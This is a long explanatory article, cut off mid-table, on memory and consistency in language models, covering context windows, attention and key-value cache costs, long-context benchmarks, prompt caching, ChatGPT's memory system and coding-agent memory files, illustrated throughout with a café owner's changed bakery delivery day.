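# Long-term memory and consistency in AI systems: what is still unsolved

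## How language models hold information, and what is said to be missing

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The model is trained once, at great expense, and ordinary use does not change it afterwards. It therefore does not retain a customer's name or learn from yesterday's mistake unless other software supplies that information again. Its performance can also be uneven. The same model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next, or solve olympiad mathematics problems and then get a school-level question wrong. Researchers discuss the first weakness as a problem of memory or continual learning, and the second as one of consistency. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, counts both among the problems still to be solved before artificial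 general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

### Tokens, weights, context and harness

Language models read and write in tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens of English come to about 75 words. Common words tend to be single tokens, while rare ones are split into several. "Trumpet" is one token, but a worked example in *The difference between tokens and words* (2025) splits "Chuck Mangione plays the flugelhorn." into nine, four of them for "flugelhorn". Images and sound also become tokens, in much larger numbers.

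A language model's weights are the numbers inside its network, which training adjusts to improve its text predictions. Whatever the model can recall about the world without outside help comes from these weights. Anthropic's tutorial *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* calls this knowledge "parametric memory" and describes it as a side effect of learning to predict text. The weights normally stay fixed once the model goes into service.

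Everything else a model can draw on must be in its context. The context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once, including the answer it is writing. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a window of one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, a leading model of November 2026. Anthropic estimates that this is about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. The user's own words are often a small part of the context. The developer's instructions and saved notes come before them, and files and search results are added later. The model does not keep the conversation between turns. When a user sends a tenth message, the software resends the previous nine and their answers with it, which is the only reason the model seems to remember how the chat began.

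An agent is a model that runs in a loop. It receives information, chooses an action such as running a program, receives the result and chooses again. The software around the model is called the harness. In the coding agent that Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses as an example, the harness calls the model, handles its requests to use tools and determines when to stop. Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing models, uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions, while Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms. In that wider sense, the harness controls what the model sees and what is kept from one step to the next. Anthropic points out that an agent's test score therefore measures the model and the harness together. The same model can seem more forgetful in one product than in another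 because the harness is different.

### One fact, from Monday to Friday

Suppose a café owner tells an AI assistant on Monday that the bakery now delivers on Wednesdays instead of Thursdays. On Friday, the owner asks for next week's staff rota. The rota will be right only if Monday's remark affects what the model does on Friday, and the remark could have been stored in any of three places in the meantime.

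The remark could still be in the context. If the owner has kept the same conversation open, the sentence is still there word for word. The software has re-sent it with every message, which costs money and takes computing time, and Anthropic's *Context windows* cautions that more context "isn't automatically better". A long conversation may also reach the limit. Many products then use compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter version. In the procedure Anthropic describes, the app holds back the owner's next message, has the model summarise the conversation so far, replaces the history with the summary, and then passes the message on. The summary may not mention the bakery. If the owner opened a new conversation on Friday, its context does not include the remark.

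An outside store avoids that last problem. On Monday the assistant writes a note to a file or database, and on Friday the harness inserts the note into the context before the owner's first message. In Anthropic's example, a user states a preference on a Tuesday and the assistant respects it in a new conversation on Thursday. When the store is too large to insert whole, the harness searches it and copies in what it finds, which is called retrieval. The owner can read, correct and delete the notes. But on Monday the assistant has to judge that the remark is worth writing down, and deal with any older note that still gives Thursday as the day. On Friday the search has to connect a request about staffing with a note about bread. Even if all of this works, the note has an effect only when it is back in the context. Anthropic compares the arrangement to *Memento*, the film about a man who cannot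 form new memories and relies on messages he leaves himself.

The third place is the weights, which conversation alone does not change. Storing the café's delivery day there would require fine-tuning, which Anthropic's *Glossary* defines as training a pretrained model further. If that succeeded, the model could plan around Wednesday with nothing about the bakery in its context, and might apply the fact in situations where a search would not have looked for it. But many customers share one set of weights, so the delivery day would have to go into either a private version of the model or everybody's. Training on new material can also damage what the network learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

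So present systems manage with only the first two places. Researchers disagree about whether these will be enough in the long run, and Hassabis is among those who doubt it.

### What Hassabis counts as unsolved

Hassabis ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, when he became its chairman and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). His fullest recent statement on memory comes from an earlier interview with Garry Tan of the start-up investor Y Combinator, dated 29 April 2026 and transcribed in *How to Build the Future* (2026). It concerns the models of that spring.

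Tan asked how much of the final architecture of AGI already exists. Hassabis expected it to include today's main ingredients, which are training on huge amounts of text, further training on human feedback, and reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. He considered continual learning, long-term reasoning, "some aspects of memory", and how to make the systems more consistent to be still unsolved. Continual learning means making lasting improvements from experience after the initial training, without losing earlier abilities. Hassabis had given an everyday example of long-term reasoning in a January interview at Davos (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*): a person spends four years on a degree to have a better job in ten years.

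He considered all four necessary for AGI but was much less sure that they require new ideas. Existing techniques might be enough with scale and incremental innovation, or one or two big ideas at most might still be missing. He put the odds at about 50-50. Three months earlier he had told Kantrowitz that, if pushed, he would side with those who expect big innovations to be needed. The two answers differ only slightly, and both are impressions rather than calculations. He has an unusually good view of the research, but he also has a laboratory to promote, and in January he presented its ability to pursue both routes at once as one of its advantages.

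Hassabis compares a model's context window to human working memory, the small store in which people hold what they are thinking about at the moment. Working memory holds about seven digits, while a context window can hold a million tokens or more. He objects that developers use the window to store everything, including things that are unimportant or wrong, an approach he called "pretty brute force". People can manage with a small working memory because nearly everything they know is already sorted and stored elsewhere, whereas a model has to use its window for both current work and long-term storage.

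Hassabis argued that even if a bigger window stored everything perfectly, it would still take work to find the item that matters for the decision at hand. In the café example, an archive of every sentence the owner ever typed would contain the remark about Wednesday, but the system would still have to pick it out on Friday, when the question does not mention the bakery. With video, volume is also a problem. Hassabis estimates that a million tokens hold only about 20 minutes of live footage if a system records it naively, and he wants assistants that can follow a person's life over a month or two. At that rate, thirty days of sixteen waking hours would take about 1.4 billion tokens.

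He would prefer something closer to what the brain does. His doctoral research was on the hippocampus, a brain region essential for forming memories of events. McDowell (2026) and Jennifer Aaker, introducing a Stanford conversation with him, recount that he showed patients with damage there lose the ability to imagine rich new scenes as well as to recall old ones. In the April interview, he said the brain replays important episodes during sleep, especially REM sleep, and so works new knowledge "gracefully" into what it already holds. He said DeepMind borrowed the idea for DQN, its 2013 program, which learned to play Atari games partly by going over successful stretches of play many times.

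Replay, in the brain or in DQN, changes the network that does the remembering, whereas saving a note leaves the network unchanged, even if a harness rewrites its notes overnight. Hassabis made the same distinction in January, when he told Kantrowitz that a good assistant should go beyond having the user's data in its context window and should have something "which actually changes the model over time". That technique, he said, "has not been cracked yet". He cited AlphaZero, DeepMind's system that learned board games from scratch, as a precedent, but added that games are far easier than the real world. In *How to Build the Future*, he named the lack of continual learning as one reason why agents can manage parts of tasks but cannot yet complete whole ones unattended, because they do not adapt to the particular setting in which they are used.

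Hassabis's example for consistency is a game of chess. He sometimes plays against Gemini, his company's model, and follows the reasoning it writes out before each move. Sometimes the model writes that a move is a blunder, fails to find a better one, and plays the blunder anyway. That could be sensible in a lost position, but Hassabis, who was a chess prodigy, took it as a fault that a precise reasoning system would not show. He suspected that the models lack some kind of introspection about their own thinking, and thought that one or two tweaks might be enough to fix this. His account is anecdotal and includes no count of games or error rate.

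### Four things that "consistency" can mean

Hassabis uses the word broadly, and people use it to cover different kinds of failure. A system can do well on one kind and badly on another, so it helps to treat them separately.

Take first the same task, set several times under the same conditions. A model usually draws each token partly by chance from a range of likely ones, so two attempts can diverge early and end in different places. Evaluators use two measures for this. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds; the other, pass^k, is the chance that all of them do. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

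pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^k = *p*^*k*.

Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts. Its chance of succeeding on all of three attempts (pass^3) is about 42%, while its chance of succeeding at least once is about 98%. Over ten attempts, the figures are roughly 6% and almost 100%. Which measure matters depends on the work. A programmer who can test ten suggestions needs only one that runs, but each of an airline's customers expects their own booking to be right. The average success rate doesn't show how consistent an agent is on each task. An agent that always solves three quarters of its tasks and never solves the rest also averages 75%, but because it is consistent, its pass^3 is 75% too.

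A system that has grasped a problem should be able to solve it however it is worded. Hassabis remarked in April that models able to solve gold-medal problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad still make elementary errors "if you pose the question in a certain way". Repeating one fixed wording would never reveal this sensitivity, because a model could answer that wording correctly a hundred times and still fail on a paraphrase.

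People also use "consistency" to mean even ability across subjects. A lack of it is commonly called "jagged intelligence", which Hassabis usually illustrates by contrasting the olympiad medals with the poor chess. In another interview, which versolexis.pages.dev's *The future of intelligence* reproduces, he said that one would expect an AGI to be consistent "across the board". This sense of consistency is the most relevant to the word "general". It is also the most demanding, since human experts are uneven too, and someone has to decide which gaps count.

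The last issue is behavior over a long run, which hardly arises for a chatbot that answers single questions but is decisive for agents. An agent changes its surroundings as it works, and each step starts from the results of earlier ones, so mistakes can spread and compound, as Anthropic notes. A wrong figure entered in the first hour is part of the context by the third, with nothing to mark it as an error. The agent may also drift from its instructions or drop a plan halfway through, even if no single step looks absurd.

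Poor memory and inconsistency are separate problems. In the chess game, memory is not at fault, because the model's verdict that the move is a blunder is still in its context, a few lines above its decision to play it. Results also vary across repeated trials, even though each attempt starts fresh from identical information. Conversely, a system could give the same sound answer to a question every time and still not remember on Friday what its owner said on Monday. Whether the two problems share a cause is an open question. They overlap in long runs, since an agent whose harness has dropped an instruction during compaction will soon act as though nobody had given it, and an observer who sees only the behaviour cannot tell forgetting from carelessness. Continual learning might also help with both, if a system that had failed at something once could permanently learn the correction. But the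 chess blunder may equally come from a flaw in how models use information already in their context, which better storage would not fix.

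## The million-token context window

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had a context window of 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words. Leading models of late 2026 have windows of a million tokens. At that size, a café owner could keep one conversation open for weeks without losing Monday's remark about the bakery's delivery day. But remembering the remark this way takes a lot of computation, because the model processes everything in the window, relevant or not. The model also may not make good use of the remark, even though it is in the context.

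### How a model consults its context

Almost every large language model is a transformer, a design that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. In a step called self-attention, a token's vector takes in information from earlier tokens. Without this step, the model could not connect Wednesday's line in a staff rota with a four-day-old sentence about bread.

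The layer first multiplies each token's vector by three matrices, whose numbers come from training. This gives three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. Roughly speaking, the query describes what information would be useful at this point in the text, the key describes what information a token has to offer, and the value is that information. The layer then compares the current token's query *q* with the key *k* of every token so far, including its own. It does so by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products, written *q*·*k*. A high result means a good match. The layer divides each result by the square root of *d*, the number of entries in the vectors, to keep the scores in a workable range, and converts the scores into weights:

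weight of token *j* = exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ / √*d*) ÷ (sum of exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ / √*d*) over all tokens *i* so far)

These attention weights (distinct from the model's own weights) are all positive and add up to 1. Finally, the layer multiplies each token's value by its attention weight and adds up the results. If the words of the bakery sentence have 90% of the weight, the sum consists mostly of their values, and the model can then plan around Wednesday. Each layer runs several such comparisons in parallel, in units called heads, and each head has its own query matrix.

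To read an input of *N* tokens, an attention head compares every token with itself and all the tokens before it, for a total of *N*(*N* + 1)/2 comparisons. That is about 500,000 for a thousand tokens and 500 billion for a million. Doubling the input roughly quadruples this work, while the rest of the model's work only doubles.

The quadratic part hardly matters in a short chat. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, which Meta released in 2024, has 70 billion weights in 80 layers, with 64 query heads per layer. At two arithmetic operations per weight, it needs about 140 billion operations per token before any comparisons. The comparisons and weighted sums add as much again only when the input reaches about 107,000 tokens. At a million tokens, far beyond the length Meta designed the model for, they would take about nine times as much computation as everything else combined.

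### The memory it takes

After reading the input, the model writes its answer one token at a time. It does not have to start from scratch for each of them. A token takes in information only from the tokens before it, so its keys and values stay the same whatever comes later, and the software can keep them. This store is the key-value cache. With it, adding a token to a million-token context takes about a million comparisons per head instead of 500 billion. The cost is memory, which grows in proportion to the length of the context:

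bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

The 2 accounts for the cache holding both a key and a value. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head size of 128 and 2 bytes per number, which comes to 327,680 bytes per token. A six-letter word takes up six bytes in a text file but about a third of a megabyte in this cache. A million tokens would need about 328 gigabytes, more than twice the 140 gigabytes that the model's weights occupy. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip when Llama 3.1 came out, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single conversation of that length would need five of them for its cache alone. The chips also have to read the whole cache again for every token of the answer. Thousands of customers can share one copy of the weights, but each conversation needs its own cache.

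Llama's cache would be eight times as large if each of its 64 query heads had its own set of keys and values instead of sharing 8 sets. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open-weight model from 2025, has over three times as many weights as Llama and 94 layers, but only 4 sets of keys and values, each the same size as Llama's. It therefore needs 192,512 bytes per token, or about 193 gigabytes for a million tokens. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish these dimensions for their leading models.

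### How much video fits

Hassabis's estimate that a million tokens hold about 20 minutes of live video implies some 830 tokens a second. Google's documentation, as quoted in *How does Gemini process videos?*, gave a lower rate of about 300 tokens a second, made up of 258 for one frame, 32 for sound and the rest for metadata. Newer models use fewer still. APIYI, a reseller of access to AI models, sent a ten-second clip to Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash in October 2026 and counted about 713 tokens for each, or 71 a second.

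| Basis | Tokens per second | Video in a million tokens | Thirty days of 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's estimate | 833 | 20 minutes | 1.4 billion tokens |
| Google's earlier documented rate | 300 | 56 minutes | 520 million tokens |
| APIYI's test | 71 | 3.9 hours | 120 million tokens |

So the estimate is high for Google's standard processing, by a factor of nearly three at the documented rate and nearly twelve at APIYI's. But in Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis was describing a system that would "naively record all the tokens", and sampling one frame per second already leaves out most of the frames. Three frames per second at 258 tokens each, with sound, would come close to the 20-minute figure. At 30 frames per second, the window would be full in about two minutes. An assistant built into glasses might well need more than one frame per second, since a person can put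 down their keys and walk off between two frames.

Hassabis's point holds at all three rates. Even at the lowest, a month of waking life is about 120 times the size of a million-token window, and storing it in a cache of Llama's design would take 40 terabytes.

TechDevNotes' *Gemini Docs* (2026) records that in September Google documented a mode in which some Gemini models move around a video's timeline and load only the frames, sound and transcript they need. Android Authority reports that the mode uses up to 88% fewer tokens and improves accuracy by up to 7%. That supports Hassabis's complaint about brute force, since the models did better with less in the window. But the mode needs a recording to go back to. A recording of a month of someone's life would have to be stored outside the window, and the problem would become one of retrieval.

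### From finding a sentence to combining facts

The first popular test of long context was the "needle in a haystack", which the engineer Greg Kamradt published in November 2023. Kamradt hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in a long text of essays by the investor Paul Graham, then asked the model for the best thing to do in San Francisco. By early 2024 Google was reporting over 99% success for Gemini 1.5 Pro, in experiments with up to ten million tokens. The test is easy, though, because the hidden sentence has nothing to do with the text around it and shares its key words with the question.

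Earlier in 2023, *Lost in the Middle*, a well-known paper by Nelson Liu and colleagues, had found that models used information less reliably when it was in the middle of their input. They gave models a question and a set of Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer, and changed that passage's position. With 20 passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered about 76% of the questions correctly when the right passage came first and 63% when it came last, but only 54% when it came tenth. It scored 56% with no passages at all, so having the answer in the middle didn't help it. These results are old, and a 2026 model may not have the same weakness.

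Later tests removed the clues that had made the needle easy to find. *NoLiMa* (2025), by Ali Modarressi and colleagues, used planted sentences that share no important words with the question. In one example, the text mentions that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the model must say which character has been to Dresden. GPT-4o scored 99% on short texts and about 70% at 32,000 tokens. The café owner's request for a rota is difficult for the same reason.

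Another test, Google DeepMind's MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution), plants several needles that look alike. OpenAI published its own version in 2025. The model receives a long artificial conversation in which the user repeats one request several times among many similar ones, for example asking for a poem about tapirs. It then has to reproduce one particular answer, such as the second poem, so it must keep track of the poems' order as well as find them. The hardest version has eight identical requests. The score measures how closely the model's text matches the original.

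Until recently, this version was difficult for most models near a million tokens. The table combines figures from AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M-Token Context*, the comparison site CodingFleet, and OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. The first two are secondary sources, and their figures differ slightly, with CodingFleet listing Claude Opus 4.6 at 76%.

| Model | Eight-needle MRCR near one million tokens | Source |
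|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.5% | AI Insight Log |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.9% | AI Insight Log |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.6% | AI Insight Log |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | AI Insight Log |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.2% | CodingFleet |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.0% | CodingFleet |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.8% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | OpenAI |

All of these models accept about a million tokens, or at least took the test at that length, yet their scores range from 18.5% to 96.3%. The size of the window is a poor guide to what a model can do with it. Progress has not been steady either, since Opus 4.7 scored less than half as much as its predecessor. GPT-6 Astra also scored 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) wrote in *GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI may have "vanquished" one of the lasting problems of long context, which seems fair on this test. Open-weight models have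 improved too. LLM Stats' *MRCR 1M* lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max at 0.835 out of 1, on what may be a different version of the test.

MRCR still only requires a model to find a passage and copy it out. GraphWalks, another OpenAI test, fills the context with a list of connections between randomly named points, and the model has to start at one point and work out which others it can reach in a given number of steps. Each step depends on the one before, and the connections are scattered through the whole input. Agentpedia, quoting Anthropic's own results, reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million. Its predecessor, Opus 4.8, fell from 85.9 to 68.1. On a simpler version, where the model only has to list the points that lead directly to a given one, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens. So in mid-2026 the model could find single connections almost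 perfectly at full length, but was less accurate when it had to chain them together.

By September 2026 Anthropic had turned to a more practical test. The long-context section of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 relies on ProgramBench, in which an agent receives a compiled program and its documentation and must rebuild the source code without decompiling it. Hidden tests check whether the copy behaves like the original. On the 166 tasks that Anthropic kept, Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of these tests, against 86.3% for Fable 5 and 85.4% for Opus 5. The work resembles what customers pay for, and some runs fill the whole million-token window. But the result is harder to interpret as a measure of memory, because the overall score combines these runs with much shorter ones, and an agent that has lost track of something can reread the file.

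The three big laboratories are hard to rank on long-context performance. OpenAI's table leaves the Claude and Gemini columns empty for MRCR, and Anthropic reports a different test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a million-token window, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)*, but that is its capacity and not a score. Opper's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model 81% for long-context reasoning, measured with questions about sets of real documents, which is lower than its MRCR score. The Artificial Analysis test of this ability originally used only about 100,000 tokens per question. Some of the errors may be reasoning failures that would also have occurred with a short text.

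### Why irrelevant text can hurt

Attention makes irrelevant text hard for a model to ignore, because the weights must add up to 1 and every token gets some share. Suppose one token holds the answer and its score is 10 points higher than that of each irrelevant token. The exponential of 10 is about 22,000, so among a thousand irrelevant tokens, the right one gets 22,000/23,000, or about 96%, of the weight. Among a million, it gets only about 2%, and the rest of the weighted sum is noise. To stay at 96%, it would need a lead of about 17 points. Real models have many attention heads and learn to produce much sharper scores for some things than for others, so this example illustrates the problem they face but does not predict their accuracy.

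Similar text causes more errors than random text. If the café's conversation contains an old message giving Thursday as the delivery day and a new one giving Wednesday, both match a query about deliveries. Self-attention has no built-in rule that a later statement replaces an earlier one, so the model must have learned to use the order of the messages and to recognise that the new one is a correction.

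*Context Rot* (2025), by Kelly Hong and colleagues at the database company Chroma, measured the effect on 18 models of that time. In one experiment, models answered questions about a user's past chats. They received either the full history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Models from every family tested did better with the short version. The full history contained everything in the short version, so the extra tokens made the answers worse. Newer models probably lose less, given the MRCR scores, but the experiment isolates the harm from keeping everything better than any single-needle test does.

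### Cheaper forms of attention

Developers have several ways of cutting the cost, and most of them involve looking at less of the context or storing it less exactly.

In sparse attention, each token attends to only some of the earlier ones. The simplest form is a sliding window. In Google's open-weight Gemma 3 (2025), five out of every six layers attend only to the last 1,024 tokens, and the sixth attends to the whole context. DeepSeek-V3.2 (also 2025) selects tokens by content. A small component that needs little compute scores all earlier tokens, and the main attention then uses only the 2,048 with the highest scores, which is about 0.2% of a million-token context. This saves most of the computation, though the small component still has to score every earlier token. It does not shrink the cache, because any token might be among the 2,048 next time. If the component does not select the bakery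 sentence, that layer works as though the sentence were not there.

Linear attention, which Angelos Katharopoulos and colleagues described in *Transformers are RNNs* (2020), replaces the growing cache with a running total of fixed size. For each token, the layer multiplies the key by the value to produce a small table of numbers, and adds the table to the total. To consult the context, it multiplies the query by the total. With keys and values of 128 numbers each, the total has 16,384 entries per head, even after a million tokens. Ordinary attention would need that much space to store the keys and values of 64 tokens. The work per token also stays constant, but recall becomes less exact. Only 128 keys of that length can be fully distinct from one another (mutually perpendicular), so when the layer stores more, looking up one key also returns traces of others.

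Hybrid designs keep some full-attention layers for exact recall. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B (2025) uses a form of linear attention in 36 of its 48 layers and full attention in the other 12, with 2 key-value heads of size 256. Its cache grows by 2 × 12 × 2 × 256 × 2 = 24,576 bytes per token, or about 25 gigabytes for a million tokens. Llama 3.1 70B, which has slightly fewer weights, would need 13 times as much. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, reported that a similar design called Kimi Linear reduced the cache by up to 75% and generated text up to six times as fast at a million tokens.

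MiniMax, another Chinese developer, released a large hybrid model in January 2025 but returned to full attention in every layer for its M2 model that October. Its developers said the hybrid had looked as good on standard tests, and that weaknesses in multi-step reasoning appeared only at larger scale. A design can therefore pass the needle test and still be worse at the multi-step reasoning that GraphWalks tests.

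Another option is to keep full attention and compress the cache. DeepSeek-V3 (2024) stores 576 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers and reconstructs the keys and values of all its heads from them. At two bytes per number, that comes to 70,272 bytes per token, or about 70 gigabytes for a million tokens. This method requires some extra computation and limits how much the heads can differ. Storing each number in one byte instead of two halves any cache but introduces rounding errors. Some systems go further and delete tokens that have received little attention so far, which is risky for long-term memory. If nothing else in the conversation had concerned the bakery by Monday, the sentence about it would be among the first deleted, because the system has to choose what to delete before the owner asks a question on Friday.

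### What caching does to the bill

Prompt caching avoids reprocessing the whole conversation at every turn, without changing the model. The provider keeps the key-value cache from the previous turn and processes only the new text. This doesn't reduce accuracy, because the stored keys and values are the same ones the model would have computed again.

Cached input is much cheaper. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) lists a price of $8 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, but only $0.20 per million for tokens read from the cache. Writing tokens to the cache costs $10 per million if they are stored for five minutes and $16 per million if they are stored for an hour. Google's discount on cached tokens for Gemini 4 Argon is 95%.

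Agents benefit most from caching because they resend their history at every step. If an agent takes 200 steps and each adds 4,000 tokens, it ends with 800,000 tokens in its context but has submitted about 80 million in total. At Fable 5.2's full price, that input would cost $643. With caching, it would cost about $24. These figures exclude the agent's output, but input is usually much larger in practice. When Artificial Analysis ran its tests on Fable 5.2, the model took in 28.3 billion tokens and produced 275 million, a ratio of about a hundred to one.

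Caching works only while the beginning of the context stays exactly the same. If the harness changes "Thursday" to "Wednesday" in a note near the top, the vectors of all later tokens change, and the model has to process everything after the correction again. Caches also expire, so a one-hour cache from Monday will be gone when a café owner comes back on Friday. Caching doesn't reduce dilution either, because the model still has to attend to all the stored tokens for each new one it writes.

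### Whether longer windows could be enough

There is a good practical case that long context windows could serve as long-term memory, at least for text. Someone who reads and writes 20,000 words a day at work uses about 27,000 tokens. A million-token window would hold over seven working weeks of that text, and ten million tokens would hold a year and a half. A model with Qwen3-Next's cache would need about 250 gigabytes for ten million tokens, which is a lot for one customer but not absurd. Within 2026, scores near a million tokens rose from under 40% for GPT-5.4 to over 96% for GPT-6 Astra, and cached input became very cheap. Most of the 2024 argument that models could not find things in a long context no longer holds.

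Selecting what to put in the context window is still cheaper than including everything. A year of that office worker's text is about 6.7 million tokens. If Fable 5.2's price for cached tokens applied at that length, consulting the text once would cost about $1.33, and an agent that did so at each of 200 steps would spend $267. A thousand tokens of well-chosen notes would cost less than a cent at the full input price. These figures illustrate Hassabis's point about the cost of looking things up. Continuous video would produce too many tokens for this approach, whatever the price.

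A longer window also leaves the model's weights unchanged. Everything the model has learned in a year with one employer remains text that it has to read and interpret again, unless a technique such as test-time training updates the weights. This makes little difference for a fact such as the day a delivery comes, but it may matter a great deal for a skill that people acquire through practice, and no long-context test measures that effect.

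Despite its own high score, OpenAI introduced an experimental feature in Codex, its coding agent, alongside GPT-6 Astra for work that outgrows the context window. The model writes notes that carry over into the next window and can search earlier windows for requirements or test results the notes left out.

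## ChatGPT's memory: saved notes and search

Since April 2024, ChatGPT has been able to carry information from one conversation into the next by keeping an outside store of notes about each user. To use the café owner's remark about the bakery, the software has to save it, find it again when it is relevant, and stop using it when the delivery day next changes.

### From a list of notes to a rewritten profile

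The 2024 version, called saved memories, was a list. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's announcement of the current version, explains that ChatGPT added to the list only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July." If the café owner mentioned the bakery in passing, ChatGPT might well not save it. The entries also went out of date, so the one about Singapore was wrong by August.

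In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that goes through a user's past chats and writes up what seems useful without being asked. At first it only supplemented the saved list, because OpenAI did not consider it good enough to work alone. Dreaming V3, which OpenAI launched on 4 June 2026, became the main system. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes its output as a prose profile with categories such as work, hobbies and travel.

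Dreaming also revises its earlier notes. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip, and ChatGPT then suggests restaurants near the user's home when asked for takeaway food.

According to OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's memory may draw on sources including past chats, saved memories, instructions the user has written, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. Memory does not retain every detail. Users can read and correct a summary of it, but the summary may omit things that ChatGPT can still use.

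The notes return to the context in two ways, the first of which is the profile itself. AI Engineer (2026) summarised a talk in which Khemani estimated ChatGPT's profile at roughly 4,000 tokens and Claude's at roughly 1,000. Khemani also reported that Claude's profile changed every 24 hours and ChatGPT's every few days. Even the longer profile takes up less than half a percent of a million-token window, which leaves ample room to include it in every conversation. But someone who exchanges 2,000 tokens a day with ChatGPT produces 730,000 in a year, more than 180 times what the profile holds.

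For everything else, ChatGPT has a search tool. The model writes a query, and the tool returns summaries of what it finds in past conversations. OpenAI says ChatGPT searches only when more context is likely to improve the answer. So on Friday, the model will have the bakery's delivery day only if it is in the profile or if the model decides to search and the results include it.

OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT recalls facts about the user, follows the user's preferences, and answers correctly when the right answer has changed over time. Glasp's *Your AI Is Dreaming About You* reports that the saved list of 2024 scored 41.5% on recall. From 2025 to 2026, recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, following preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy on time-sensitive questions from 52.2% to 75.1%, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*.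 These are large gains, but OpenAI designed the tests itself, and the new system still got about a quarter of the time-sensitive questions wrong.

### The text files that coding agents keep

Coding agents use a simpler arrangement that their users can inspect. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts each session with an empty context and loads two kinds of text file. The user writes CLAUDE.md files, which contain standing instructions such as how to build the program. Claude writes auto memory files, based on the user's corrections and preferences. Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the main auto memory file, according to *Claude Code Memory*.

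Anthropic advises users to add an instruction to CLAUDE.md when Claude makes the same mistake a second time. This lets Claude learn from errors, but only through the file, and the model may not follow what is written there. Anthropic recommends keeping each CLAUDE.md under 200 lines, because longer files make Claude less likely to comply. If two instructions contradict each other, Claude "may pick one arbitrarily". Users can run a command that looks for outdated and conflicting instructions, but it changes nothing until they approve the edits.

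OpenAI's Codex keeps a larger set of files. *Memory Lifecycle Management* (2026) describes a short summary that goes into the model's instructions, a searchable registry of what Codex has learned, summaries of earlier sessions, and a folder of "skills" (reusable procedures and scripts). From time to time, Codex compares its current selection of evidence with the previous one, merges in what is new, and drops what is no longer selected. OpenAI's *Memories* tells users to keep any rule that must always apply in a separate file, and to treat these notes as an aid to recall.

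The programmer Reece (2026) found that Codex had accumulated 7 megabytes of such notes on his computer. At about four characters per token, that is around 1.75 million tokens, too much for even a million-token context window. So Codex has to search its notes on even one programmer's work rather than load them all.

An advantage of the files is that anyone can open one and delete a line, while a rewritten profile gives the user less control over the wording. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user complained that the new system had disrupted a list they relied on as "a lightweight configuration layer". OpenAI lets some users switch back to the old list.

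### How retrieval finds a note, and how it misses one

A common way to search a large store of text is to compare meanings instead of words. The software splits the text into pieces, often a few hundred tokens long. An embedding model, a neural network trained for this purpose, turns each piece into a vector, called its embedding. Pieces with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. When a request arrives, the same model turns it into a vector, and the software compares it with each stored vector using the same multiplication that attention uses for queries and keys. If all the vectors have length 1, the result is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The software ranks the pieces by this score and pastes the best few into the context.

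Attention compares individual tokens in every layer, as the model determines which information is relevant. Retrieval happens before the model has processed any of the pieces, and it compares one vector for the whole request with one vector for each piece.

Suppose the café owner asks for next week's staff rota. Someone has to arrive early on delivery days to let the baker in, so the rota depends on Monday's remark. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries with no obvious individual meaning, but three invented entries are enough to show the problem.

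| Text | Staff | Timing | Supplies | Similarity to request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request: "Draw up next week's staff rota" | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | – |
| "Maya can't work on Tuesdays" | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.96 |
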